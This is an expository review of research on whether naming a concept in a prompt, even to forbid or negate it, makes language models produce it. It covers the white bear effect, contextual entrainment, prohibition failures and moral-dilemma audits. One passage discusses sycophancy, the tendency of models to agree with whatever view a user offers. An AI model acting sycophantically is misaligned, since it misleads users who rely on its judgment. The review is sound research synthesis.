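# Topic salience and user stance in how language models respond to what users mention

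## Mention, salience and stance, and how to tell their effects apart

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. When a user names something in a request, both the name and whatever the user said about it become part of that text, and either can affect the answer. Salience is the pull a thing has on the answer because it was mentioned at all, and stance is the user's attitude toward it. People mostly name what they want, so there is usually no need to separate the two. The distinction matters when someone names a thing in order to refuse it, because salience can then pull the answer toward something the user doesn't want.

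Suppose three users ask a model for a recipe. The first writes "a quick pasta for tonight, with anchovies", the second writes "a quick pasta for tonight, no anchovies", and the third writes only "a quick pasta for tonight". The third user would probably get a dish without anchovies anyway. The second user wants the same kind of dish but has to mention anchovies to ask for it. That may make anchovies rarer in the answers, change nothing, or make them slightly more common. Finding out which requires comparing answers to the second request with answers to the third.

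A mention is any appearance of a concept in the model's context, whatever the text says about it. The context is all the text the model receives, including the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, instructions from the company running the service and any stored notes about the user. Salience is how strongly a concept influences the model because it is present in the context. Stance is the attitude the text expresses towards the concept, which may be wanting it, rejecting it, denying it or merely reporting it. The silent baseline is the same prompt with the concept left out.

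Rejection takes several forms, and a result about one may not apply to the others. "There are no anchovies in the house" is a negated statement, which reports a fact and leaves the reader to infer its implications. "Do not mention anchovies" is a suppression instruction, which restricts what the answer may contain but doesn't indicate whether the user likes anchovies. "I can't stand anchovies" expresses a dislike without giving an instruction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) explicitly distinguishes negation, which changes the conditions under which a sentence is true, from suppression, which tries to keep a concept out of the generated text. A model could in principle interpret "not dangerous" correctly and still print a word it had been instructed to avoid.

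Before counting failures, an experimenter also has to decide whether a failure means including the unwanted item or just mentioning it. A recipe that ends with "I have left out the anchovies" satisfies a request for a dish without anchovies but breaks an instruction not to mention them.

### The three-condition test

Suppose an experimenter sends each version of the pasta request to a model many times and counts the recipes that list anchovies as an ingredient. Write $P_0$ for the rate at the silent baseline, $P_+$ for the rate after an approving mention and $P_-$ for the rate after a rejecting one. Then

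$$\text{mention effect} = P_- - P_0, \qquad \text{stance effect} = P_+ - P_-.$$

A positive mention effect means that refusing something made it more likely than never naming it. A negative mention effect means that refusing it made it less likely. The stance effect measures how much the answers depend on what the user said about the thing, given that the user named it. The two effects add up to $P_+ - P_0$, the total difference between asking for something and never naming it.

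A hypothetical example shows why both measures are necessary. Suppose anchovies appear in 2% of recipes when the user doesn't mention them, 60% when the user asks for them and 5% when the user refuses them. The stance effect is 55 percentage points (60 minus 5), so the answers follow the user's wishes closely. But the mention effect is +3 points (5 minus 2), so a user who dislikes anchovies would have done slightly better not to mention them.

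Suppose instead that the ingredient is garlic, which appears in 90% of recipes at the silent baseline and in 40% after "no garlic". The mention effect is −50 points, so the refusal removed garlic from more than half of the recipes that would otherwise have contained it. A user who still gets garlic after refusing it will reasonably conclude that the model ignores instructions, because the user doesn't see the baseline. If asking for garlic puts it into 95% of recipes, the stance effect is 55 points, the same as for anchovies, even though naming the unwanted ingredient helped the user here and hurt the user in the anchovy case.

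A study therefore can't distinguish an instruction that works too weakly from one that backfires unless it includes a baseline of prompts that don't mention the topic. For example, 40% of answers might contain garlic after the user forbids it. If the baseline is 90%, the instruction works but too weakly. If the baseline is 10%, the instruction quadruples the share of answers with garlic. Adding a group that asks for garlic does not help, since neither $P_+$ nor $P_-$ measures how often garlic appears when the user doesn't mention it. The user should keep and strengthen the instruction in the first case, but drop it in the second.

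The baseline rate limits how large the mention effect can be. With a baseline of 2%, the effect cannot fall below −2 percentage points, and with a baseline of 90% it cannot exceed +10, so backfiring can cause the largest increase when the forbidden thing was unlikely to begin with. Small effects also take large samples to detect. An experimenter needs close to 600 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. The mention effect is also a net figure. Presence may raise the rate while rejection lowers it more, producing a negative number that hides a real effect of salience. A neutral mention ("my neighbour was talking about anchovies") helps to separate the two effects because it supplies presence with almost no stance.

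Ramnauth and Scassellati ran a version of this test, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose internals are open to researchers. They wrote matched prompts for each of 17 concepts. For example, one prompt only asked for a description of an arctic environment, another also told the model to include a white bear, and another told it not to mention one. The model named the target concept in 10.0% of outputs when the prompt didn't mention it, 48.3% when the prompt requested it and 0% when the prompt forbade it. That gives a mention effect of −10.0 points and a stance effect of 48.3 points, so forbidding the concept did not make the model name it more often. Forbidding an unrelated concept, such as flowers, left the rate at 12.3%, which suggests that the drop came from banning the particular concept rather than from the presence of a ban. However, the 0% may not reflect the model's behavior,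 because the paper's analyses of suppression exclude outputs that name the forbidden concept. If those outputs were removed before this count, the rate would be zero regardless of what the model wrote.

The baseline can also be used to classify individual failures. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave another small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 questions with one natural one-word answer and computed the probability of that word with and without an instruction not to use it. Rana calls the probability without the instruction semantic pressure. The model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word on 624 of the questions. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27.2% of those failures, lowered it by more than ten percentage points but not far enough in 39.9%, and barely changed it in the remaining 32.9%. These cases can't be told apart from the answers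 alone. The instruction also raised the probability in 12.8% of the cases where the model complied, so it did so on roughly one question in six overall. Prohibitions therefore do sometimes backfire in this model, but most of its failures happen without the instruction making the word more likely.

### From a prompt to the next word

Rana's measurement requires access to the model's probabilities, and much of the later evidence requires access to its internal states. Understanding both requires a little knowledge of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

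A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up each token in a fixed table to get a vector, which is a long list of numbers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how the vectors then pass through a stack of layers and a final component converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

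At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The term marked FFN comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The term marked MHA comes from attention, and attention is how information travels between positions: each of its components, the attention heads, reads from the stream of one token and writes into the stream of another. After the last layer $L$ the model computes

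$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad P(\text{next token is } w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

LN rescales the vector, and $W_U$ turns it into a list $z$ with one score for each token in the vocabulary. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. $P_0$, $P_+$ and $P_-$ all come from these probabilities, either directly, as the probability of a word, or through repeated sampling.

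Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel between layers, where whatever a layer writes persists unless another layer actively deletes it. In "with anchovies" and "no anchovies", the word "anchovies" starts from the same entries in the lookup table. The "no" can change what happens only through further computation, as attention carries it to later positions, and the original entry stays in the stream unless something cancels it. So it is quite plausible that something the user refuses leaves a trace. The trace need not make the word more likely, since later layers can also use it to lower the word's score.

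Researchers look for such traces with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to predict a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati use a common form,

$$f_c(h) = \sigma(w_c^\top h + b_c),$$

in which $h$ is an activation vector, $w_c$ and $b_c$ are numbers fitted for the concept $c$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. A high score on "no anchovies" would show that information about anchovies is recoverable at that point in the network. It would not show that the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this and other weaknesses of the method, which has been popular in spite of them.

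A concept vector is a direction in activation space associated with a concept. *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (2025) describes the standard way to find one for a property such as truthfulness, which is to average the activations at the last token of many examples that have the property. Researchers often subtract the average for examples that lack it. Steering means adding this vector to a model's activations while it runs. Unlike probing, steering can test whether a direction affects the output. If adding the anchovy direction puts more anchovies into the recipes, the direction helps produce them.

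### The white bear

The suspicion that telling someone not to think of something makes them think of it comes from psychology and predates language models. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked 34 students to sit alone and say aloud whatever came to mind. For one five-minute period the students tried not to think of a white bear, and for another they tried to think of one. In both periods they rang a bell whenever the bear came to mind. Half of them did the suppression task first. On average, the bear came up 6.78 times during suppression and 19.22 times when students were trying to think of it. The instruction to suppress the thought thus had a large effect, though neither group kept the bear away for long. Paradoxically, students who had suppressed the thought first reported it about 22 times when they then had to think of it, against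 about 16 times for those who started with that task. In a second experiment, some students were given a single substitute thought, a red Volkswagen, to turn to whenever they thought of the bear. They did not suppress the bear any better, but most of the later increase disappeared.

Wegner's explanation, ironic process theory (*Ironic processes of mental control*, 1994), is that suppressing a thought starts two processes. An operating process searches for other things to think about, which takes effort. A monitoring process checks for the unwanted thought, which takes very little effort but keeps that thought easy to bring to mind. As long as the person has attention to spare, the search keeps the thought away. Under mental load, such as time pressure or having to remember a string of digits, the search weakens while the monitoring continues, so the unwanted thought should come up more often.

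Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested this prediction by pooling 31 studies. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with positive values where suppression backfired. During suppression, the pooled effect was −1.38 without mental load and +0.34 with it, as the theory predicts. The later rebound, the famous part of the 1987 result, was only 0.19, and was not distinguishable from zero after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, goes further and judges the evidence for paradoxical effects insufficient, because healthy people can usually suppress a thought in the short run and the rebound replicates poorly.

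Even the positive result measures an effect of stance rather than mention. Wang and colleagues compared people avoiding a thought with people deliberately concentrating on it, and excluded studies whose only comparison group could think freely. In the terms of the three-condition test, they compared $P_-$ with $P_+$, which is the stance effect with its sign reversed. A value of +0.34 means that people under load had the thought more readily when avoiding it than when pursuing it. Part of that gap may arise because people pursuing the thought also do worse under load, so the result does not show that avoidance raised the thought above its level in people who were never told about the target. A free-thinking group would not have provided a no-mention baseline either. In the standard procedure that Niczyporuk describes, the experimenter names the target to everyone, because all participants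 have to signal when it comes to mind.

A different experiment, the think/no-think procedure, comes closer to a proper baseline. People learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and try to keep the second out of mind. Niczyporuk reports that on a surprise test, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs that the experimenter never brought up again. Suppression therefore works when compared with something close to no mention. It matters, though, that during suppression people see only the first word, and nobody repeats the second.

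The choice of comparison also matters in research on language models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports ironic rebound in these models. It compares prompts that contain the instruction "do not mention X" with neutral prompts without it, which is close to a silent baseline. But its main measure of rebound compares the word's probability with its average in the prompts that have the most filler text after the instruction, and those prompts still contain the instruction. A word can be more likely just after the instruction than a thousand tokens later, yet less likely at both points than if the prompt had never mentioned it.

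## The view that naming something makes a model more likely to produce it

The association view holds that a language model continues a text with words that usually accompany the words already in it, and that a "no" or a "do not" has little effect on which words those are. Asking for pasta with "no anchovies" would then make anchovies more likely to appear in the recipe, and perhaps also the capers and olives that often accompany them. In the three-condition test, the view predicts a positive mention effect, with $P_-$ above $P_0$.

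There are good reasons to expect something like this from a system that learned by predicting text. A news article stating that a suspect had no gun is more likely to use the word "gun" again than one that never mentions guns. People mostly deny or forbid things that are already relevant, so even a denial is evidence that the topic will come up again. The transformer's design is another reason, because what the word "anchovies" adds to the residual stream stays there unless later computation cancels it. Ramnauth and Scassellati could still detect forbidden concepts in a model's activations, and they cite older tests in which models treated negated statements much like affirmative ones.

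A weaker version of the view is that mentioning a word always raises its probability, but prohibiting it may lower the probability by more than that. Prohibitions can still work under this version, so evidence for it is not evidence that they backfire.

### Contextual entrainment

The best evidence that a word's presence alone matters comes from experiments that don't tell the model to avoid the word. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models simple factual questions, with and without other text in front. For example, they asked what color mangoes are on the inside after the sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", or after the single random word "Promotion", and measured how this changed the probability of answering "Ottawa" or "Promotion". Words like these became more likely in every model, even when they were random. Their probabilities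 typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

Niu and colleagues call this effect contextual entrainment. It differs from the copying already known in transformers, where a model that has seen "A B" predicts B when A appears again. Entrainment doesn't need a repeated cue. For example, nothing in a question about mangoes resembles the text around "Promotion". Niu and colleagues traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of the attention heads. When they set those heads' output to zero, the models answered much as they did without the extra text.

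The same sensitivity to context can be useful. Llama-3.1-8B favored "love" and "football" when completing a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. It favored "Spanish" when a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia came first.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. In the six models they studied most closely, putting a sentence in the prompt raised its log-probability by an average of 2.02 per token, which makes each token about seven times as likely. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, barely changed this increase, which for Llama-3.1-8B was 2.11 before tuning and 2.14 after. However, tuning did reduce the loss of accuracy. A false statement about the subject of the question cut accuracy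 from 79% to 22% in the untuned model and from 79% to 55% in the tuned model.

In one test, Liu and Chu had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write pairs of opposing opinions on questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Putting the supporting opinion in the prompt also raised the probability of the opposing one. The gain was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per token in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Stating one side of an issue made both sides more likely, as the association view predicts. Part of the gain may come from words the two opinions share.

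Whether the pull of a mention fades as models grow depends on the kind of mention. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They fitted the curve

$$E(N) = a \cdot N^b,$$

where $E$ is the increase in a word's score before the softmax and $N$ is the number of parameters. For words from false statements, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", $b$ was −0.33, and the increase shrank from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. For random words $b$ was +0.22, and the increase grew from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned and at picking up patterns from the context. "No anchovies" is neither a false claim nor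 a random word, so it is unclear which trend it would follow.

### Ironic rebound after "do not mention"

Mann and colleagues tested prohibitions directly. Their dataset, ReboundBench, contains about 5,000 prompts built from a template. Each prompt introduces a topic, forbids a word and then adds other text, called a distractor. For example, one prompt asks for a text about farm animals, adds "Do not mention sheep" and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The distractors range from 0 to 1,024 tokens and come in three kinds. Semantic distractors are coherent text on the topic that avoids the forbidden word, syntactic distractors are grammatical sentences with little content, and repetition distractors restate what the prompt has already said. At the end of each prompt, they recorded the probability that the next word would be the forbidden one.

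Their measure of rebound is

$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \overline{\log_2 p(X \mid \ell \ge 0.95)},$$

where $X$ is the forbidden word and $\ell$ ranks the distractors by length from 0 to 1. The second term is the average over the longest 5% of distractors. A value of 1 means that the word is twice as likely as it is after those.

Eight of the nine models showed clear rebound, which was strongest soon after the instruction. Mann and colleagues write in their abstract that rebound intensifies with longer distractors, but their detailed results show the opposite. In all eight models, it fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractors. They also report that semantic distractors produce the most rebound, followed by syntactic distractors and then repetition, but measured by total rebound, this order holds in only four of the nine models. In Qwen3-14B, syntactic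 distractors produced the most, and in Bloom-560M, repetition kept the forbidden word slightly more likely than semantic text did.

Contextual entrainment could produce this pattern without any ironic effect of the prohibition. The probability of "sheep" might fade in the same way after "Do mention sheep" or "The neighbor keeps sheep". The study's neutral prompts, which leave out the instruction, would help here. Mann and colleagues use them to define a suppression score,

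$$S(L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(X \mid \text{neutral}) - \log p(X \mid \text{forbidden})\right],$$

for distractors of length $L$. This is the mention effect on a logarithmic scale with its sign reversed, so a negative score would mean that the prohibition backfired. However, they report no values for it. Their published results therefore don't establish that forbidding sheep made any model more likely to write about sheep than leaving them out of the prompt would have.

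The choice of models also limits the study. GPT-2 Small, LFM2-350M, Pythia-410M and Bloom-560M have fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest two, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-OSS-20B, have about 20 billion. Five of the nine models date from between 2019 and 2023 and were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Such a model treats "Do not mention sheep" as part of a document to continue, and a document containing that sentence may well mention sheep again. Of the other four, LFM2-350M, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B showed rebound, but GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, showed almost none. Mann and colleagues suspect that its training on synthetic data explains the difference, but they did not test this. They also measured only the probability of the next word and did not have the models write answers, so the forbidden word could still be very unlikely even after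 a large rise in its probability.

In a second experiment, Mann and colleagues tested whether the models distinguish attitudes towards the same thing. For each concept, they compared the probability of a neutral continuation with that of a negative one. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the neutral continuation was about 2,500 times as likely (a gap of 11.3 bits), and in GPT-NeoX-20B the gap was 5.7 bits. The models respond to the difference in wording, but the gap may only reflect that neutral sentences are more common. Models with a larger gap tended to show longer-lasting rebound, with a correlation of about 0.44. If each of the nine models counts as one data point, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

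Finally, Mann and colleagues switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time to see which affected the forbidden word's probability. Most of the model's roughly 1,000 heads made little difference, and 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were in layers 8 to 13 of 32, and the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17. In total, 29.7% of heads lowered the word's probability and 26.7% raised it. This fits the weaker version of the association view, in which a prohibition both suppresses and amplifies the word. The amplifying heads may have nothing to do with prohibitions, though. Niu and colleagues found heads that promote any recently mentioned word in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and Mann and colleagues did not repeat their test on prompts that mention a word without forbidding it.

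### Two audits of moral dilemmas

Two studies from January 2026 seem to show a much more alarming failure, in which models endorse an act because someone has said it is wrong. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, gave 23 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just done a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads a proposal about what he should do and must answer "agree" or "disagree". Each dilemma has four versions of the proposal, and each model answered each version 30 times, giving 39,975 usable answers.

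Fifteen of the models were commercial systems from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other eight were small open models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. Elkins and Chun counted an answer as endorsing the robbery if it agreed with "They should rob the store" or disagreed with "They should not rob the store." By this count, the small open models endorsed the robbery in 29% of answers to the first statement and 80% of answers to the negated one.

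Elkins and Chun illustrate the second figure by saying that open models disagree with "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time, but 80% is the average over all 14 dilemmas. A second audit of 16 models on the same dilemmas, Elkins and Chun (2026), *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gives figures for the robbery itself. The small open models rejected "should not rob" in 100% of answers and the American commercial models in 98%. The two audits share authors, scenarios and many models, so the second is not an independent replication.

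These numbers greatly overstate how often the models favored the act. For the second audit, two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the short explanation with each decision. Of the 102 responses that the agree-or-disagree count treated as endorsements, 39 did not support the act. The error rate was highest for the compound negation, "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store", where 26 of 57 apparent endorsements (45.6%) did not support the act. The model opposed the act in 17 of those 26 responses and mostly hedged or refused to take a position in the other nine.

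The main effect of simple negation also disappears when humans code the responses. After weighting the sample to match the full set of responses, Elkins and Chun estimate that the models supported the act in 34% of responses to "should", 26% of responses to "should not" and 42% of responses to the compound negation. The sample is too small for fine comparisons, but it shows no sign that "should not" made the models more likely to support the act.

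The response format probably contributed to the mismatch. It put the decision before the explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before writing anything about the dilemma. In 32% of the coded responses from small open models, the explanation contradicted the decision. A model might answer "disagree" to "They should not rob the store" and then explain that robbery is wrong, as though it had disagreed with the robbery instead of the sentence.

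### Disagreeing with both sides

The table converts the first audit's results back into the answers the models gave, which makes the pattern easier to understand. It shows how often each group disagreed with each proposal, averaged over all 14 dilemmas, with the robbery as the example.

| "They should…" | Small open models | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rob the store" | 71% | 75% | 69% |
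| "not rob the store" | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| "save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" | 54% | 66% | 66% |
| "not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" | 97% | 61% | 49% |

The small open models mostly disagreed, whatever the statement. A model that always answered "disagree" would score 0% endorsement on "should" and 100% on "should not", which would count as a complete reversal in the audits. The commercial models changed their answers as the "not" requires, the Chinese ones most clearly.

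Elkins and Chun attribute the failures to association, writing that the models attend to "rob the store" and ignore "NOT". This would explain why the models gave similar answers to the proposals with and without "not". But even if it is right, it does not support the claim that naming a thing promotes it. The small open models usually rejected the act when the proposal recommended it, so if they ignored the "not", they would usually reject the act in the negated proposal too.

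A general tendency to answer "no" would produce much the same answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts, some posed as a choice between two labels and some as yes-or-no questions. In English, the yes-or-no form increased answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when the question was "Do you disagree…?", where "no" means agreement. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most models, unlike people, lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas, so their advice changes with the wording of the question. They compared models before and after the training that makes them chatbots, and concluded that this training probably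 causes the bias.

One dilemma in the second audit fits neither explanation. A soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small open models scored 100% endorsement on both "should fire" and "should not fire". Under Elkins and Chun's scoring rule, this means that the models agreed with the first proposal and disagreed with the second, which is consistent. Elkins and Chun take the scores as a sign that the models ignored the negation, but a model that ignored "not" would have agreed with both proposals, and a model that always disagreed would have rejected both.

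Elkins and Chun also consider sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever view a user puts to them. If the models were simply sycophantic, they would agree with both "should" and "should not", but the small open models did the reverse. It is harder to rule out that the models side with a sympathetic person, such as a father trying to help his daughter, whatever the sentence proposes. In the robbery dilemma, the small open models always agreed that he should save her even by robbing the store, and they rejected not saving her in 98% of answers. They may have rejected the second proposal more out of concern for the daughter than approval of robbery, because its "not" applies to saving her. However, sympathy does not explain the overall results, since the same models agreed with the "even if" version only 31% of the time on average across all 14 dilemmas.

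Models that reason before answering made smaller errors, though not in every case. Elkins and Chun measure a model's instability as the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four proposals. In the second audit, this gap was 0.47 for xAI's Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. In the first audit, reasoning cut Grok's average gap from 0.48 to 0.23 but raised it from 0 to 0.57 on the military dilemmas, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 improved only from 0.39 to 0.32. The paired versions may also differ in ways other than reasoning. Reasoning could help by giving a model time to process the "not", as the association view suggests, or equally by letting it work out what "disagree" means before choosing it.

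### Which of these studies has a silent baseline

Neither audit includes a baseline in which nothing in the prompt hints at the act. Every proposal names the act or the goal it serves, and the robbery story includes the detail that the store would be easy to rob. A baseline would need a version of the story without that detail and an open question about what the father should do. An experimenter could then compare how often models suggest robbery on their own with how often they suggest it after someone has ruled it out.

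The entrainment experiments include a baseline with no mention, in which the model sees only the question. They show that a mention by itself raises a word's probability in both tuned and untuned models. This supports the weaker version of the association view, but the experiments contain no refusals, so they don't show how much of the increase a refusal would cancel. Rana's measurements, which compare prohibitions against the same kind of baseline, suggest that a refusal usually outweighs the effect of the mention.

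## The view that models register a prohibition but stronger expectations override it

The override view holds that a prohibition lowers the probability of the forbidden word and fails mainly when the word was very likely to begin with. "No anchovies" would make anchovies rarer in almost any recipe, but might not keep them out of a puttanesca, which normally contains them. In the three-condition test, the view predicts a negative mention effect and frequent failures for words the model strongly expects.

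The same prohibition could work for one word and fail for another if the second word was much more likely to begin with. Suppose the prohibition divides a word's odds by 50. A word with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 50, or about 2%. A word with a probability of 99.9% has odds of 999 to 1, which become about 20 to 1, or about 95%.

Older experiments show that expectation can override an instruction even when the prompt never names the expected word. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), called Memo Trap, asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". The usual ending, "fonder", isn't in the prompt, yet in most model families the larger models failed more often. Training a model to reason before it answers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), OpenAI's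 o1 decoded simple ciphers correctly 92% of the time when the hidden text was highly probable and 47% of the time when it was very improbable. Because neither task contains a prohibition, these results don't show how much a prohibition helps.

### Semantic pressure and the rate of failure

Rana's experiment with forbidden one-word answers measures this. Its 2,500 prompts include idioms ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___", answer "bush"), facts (the chemical symbol for gold, answer "Au"), common-sense questions and more open-ended sentences. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each prompt 16 times with the prohibition in place, for a total of 40,000 answers.

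Semantic pressure, the probability of the word when nothing forbids it, is

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} p(v \mid \text{prompt}) \cdot p(\text{the word ends here} \mid \text{prompt}, v),$$

where $v$ runs over spellings of the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". The second factor is the probability that the next token doesn't start with a letter or digit, so "Paris." counts but "Parisian" does not. The result is the silent baseline of the three-condition test.

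The curve that best relates semantic pressure to the chance of a violation is

$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

For a word with $P_0 = 0.1$, the expression in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. For a word with $P_0 = 0.95$, it is −0.33 and the predicted rate is about 42%. The table compares the curve with the rates Rana observed.

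| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Observed violations | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The failure rate rises with pressure, as the override view predicts, but less smoothly than the curve. It is flat at pressures between 0.4 and 0.8 and then doubles. The model still avoids the most expected words more than half the time.

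Prohibitions fail most often for the words whose use they reduce most from the baseline. At $P_0 = 0.95$, the curve implies that the prohibition cuts use of the word from 95% to 42%, a mention effect of −53 points. At $P_0 = 0.1$, it cuts use from 10% to about 6%, a mention effect of −4 points.

For very unlikely words, however, the curve implies that a prohibition backfires. It never falls below 5%, so a word with a baseline of 1% would become about five times as likely when forbidden. This effect could be real, but the curve is a poor guide here because the lowest range combines 1,004 prompts with different baselines. The two rates also differ slightly, because semantic pressure covers only answers that begin with the word, while a violation is any answer that contains it.

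### Priming failures and override failures

In a priming failure, the instruction raises the probability of the forbidden word, and the model produces it. In an override failure, the instruction substantially lowers the word's probability, but the word remains the most likely answer. Priming failures are expected under the association view, and override failures under the override view.

By these definitions, 27% of the failures in Rana's data were priming failures and 40% were override failures. In the remaining third, the probability barely changed, which fits neither view well. Rana concludes that most failures are better described as suppression that never takes effect.

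However, measuring the change in percentage points probably overstates the size of this last group. In the earlier example, a prohibition that cut a word's odds by a factor of 50 lowered its probability only from 99.9% to 95%. Under Rana's threshold of ten percentage points, that prohibition counts as having barely any effect. Some failures in the last group may therefore be override failures in which the word was initially so likely that even strong suppression barely lowered its probability. Measuring the change in odds would separate them from cases where the instruction had no effect.

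### Where the prohibition takes effect in the network

Rana used three methods to find where failures and successes diverge inside the model. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. The second, direct logit attribution, splits a word's final score into contributions from each part of the network. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. For a word $w$,

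$$z_w \approx \frac{1}{s}\, W_U[w] \cdot \Big( h_0 + \sum_\ell \big(\Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}\big) \Big),$$

where $W_U[w]$ is the row of the readout matrix for that word, $h_0$ is the starting vector and $s$ is the factor by which the final normalization rescales the stream.

Both methods place the divergence in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28 layers. In these layers, the feed-forward networks raise the forbidden word's score and attention lowers it. Among prompts with a semantic pressure of at least 0.8, the last feed-forward network added 9.66 to the score in successes and 12.43 in failures, while attention in the same layer subtracted 1.18 and 0.78, respectively. Most of the gap in that layer therefore comes from the larger feed-forward contribution, and only a little from weaker suppression by attention. These scores have limited meaning on their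 own because a word's probability depends on how its score compares with those of other words, which the same networks may also be raising.

The third method, activation patching, tests cause and effect. Rana ran the model with and without the prohibition and saved the residual stream from the run without it. Rana then reran the model with the prohibition, substituting the saved stream at one layer. If this made the forbidden word more likely, the prohibition had been lowering its probability through that layer.

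Swaps in layers 0 to 17 changed the probability by less than one percentage point, presumably because later layers could still read the instruction from its place in the prompt. In cases where suppression succeeded, swaps in layers 24 and 25 raised the probability by 2 to 7 points, and swaps in the last two layers raised it by 24 to 38 points. Much of the suppression in these cases therefore seems to happen at the very end of the network.

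In failures, the swaps had the opposite effect. Substituting the stream from the run without the prohibition in the last four layers made the word 11 to 15 points less likely, so the prohibition had been making it more likely on average. The selection of prompts probably explains the apparent conflict with the finding that only 27% of failures were priming failures. The patching experiment used 50 prompts from each range of semantic pressure. Prompts in the top range account for about 70% of failures in the full set but, at the observed violation rates, would account for only about 40% in this sample. The rest would come from lower ranges, where priming is more common because a word with a baseline below 20% can seldom become the model's most probable answer unless something raises its probability.

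### Testing the priming account against its base rate

The first version of Rana's paper, from January 2026, reached almost the opposite conclusion, classifying 87.5% of failures as priming failures. It counted a failure as priming if the instruction had raised the forbidden word's probability, or if the model's attention to that word exceeded its attention to the negation in the instruction. In one example, the model had to complete the idiom "By the ___" without using "book", and answered "book" anyway. Its attention in the instruction was 0.30 to "book" and 0.11 to "do not". This difference does not necessarily mean that the model processed the word but not the negation.

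The November 2026 revision also checks how often each sign appears when the model obeys. The last two columns of the table follow from the 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

| Sign | Share of failures | Share of successes | Failure rate with the sign | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the forbidden word than to "do not" | 90% | 93% | 24% | 32% |
| The instruction raised the word's probability | 27% | 13% | 41% | 22% |

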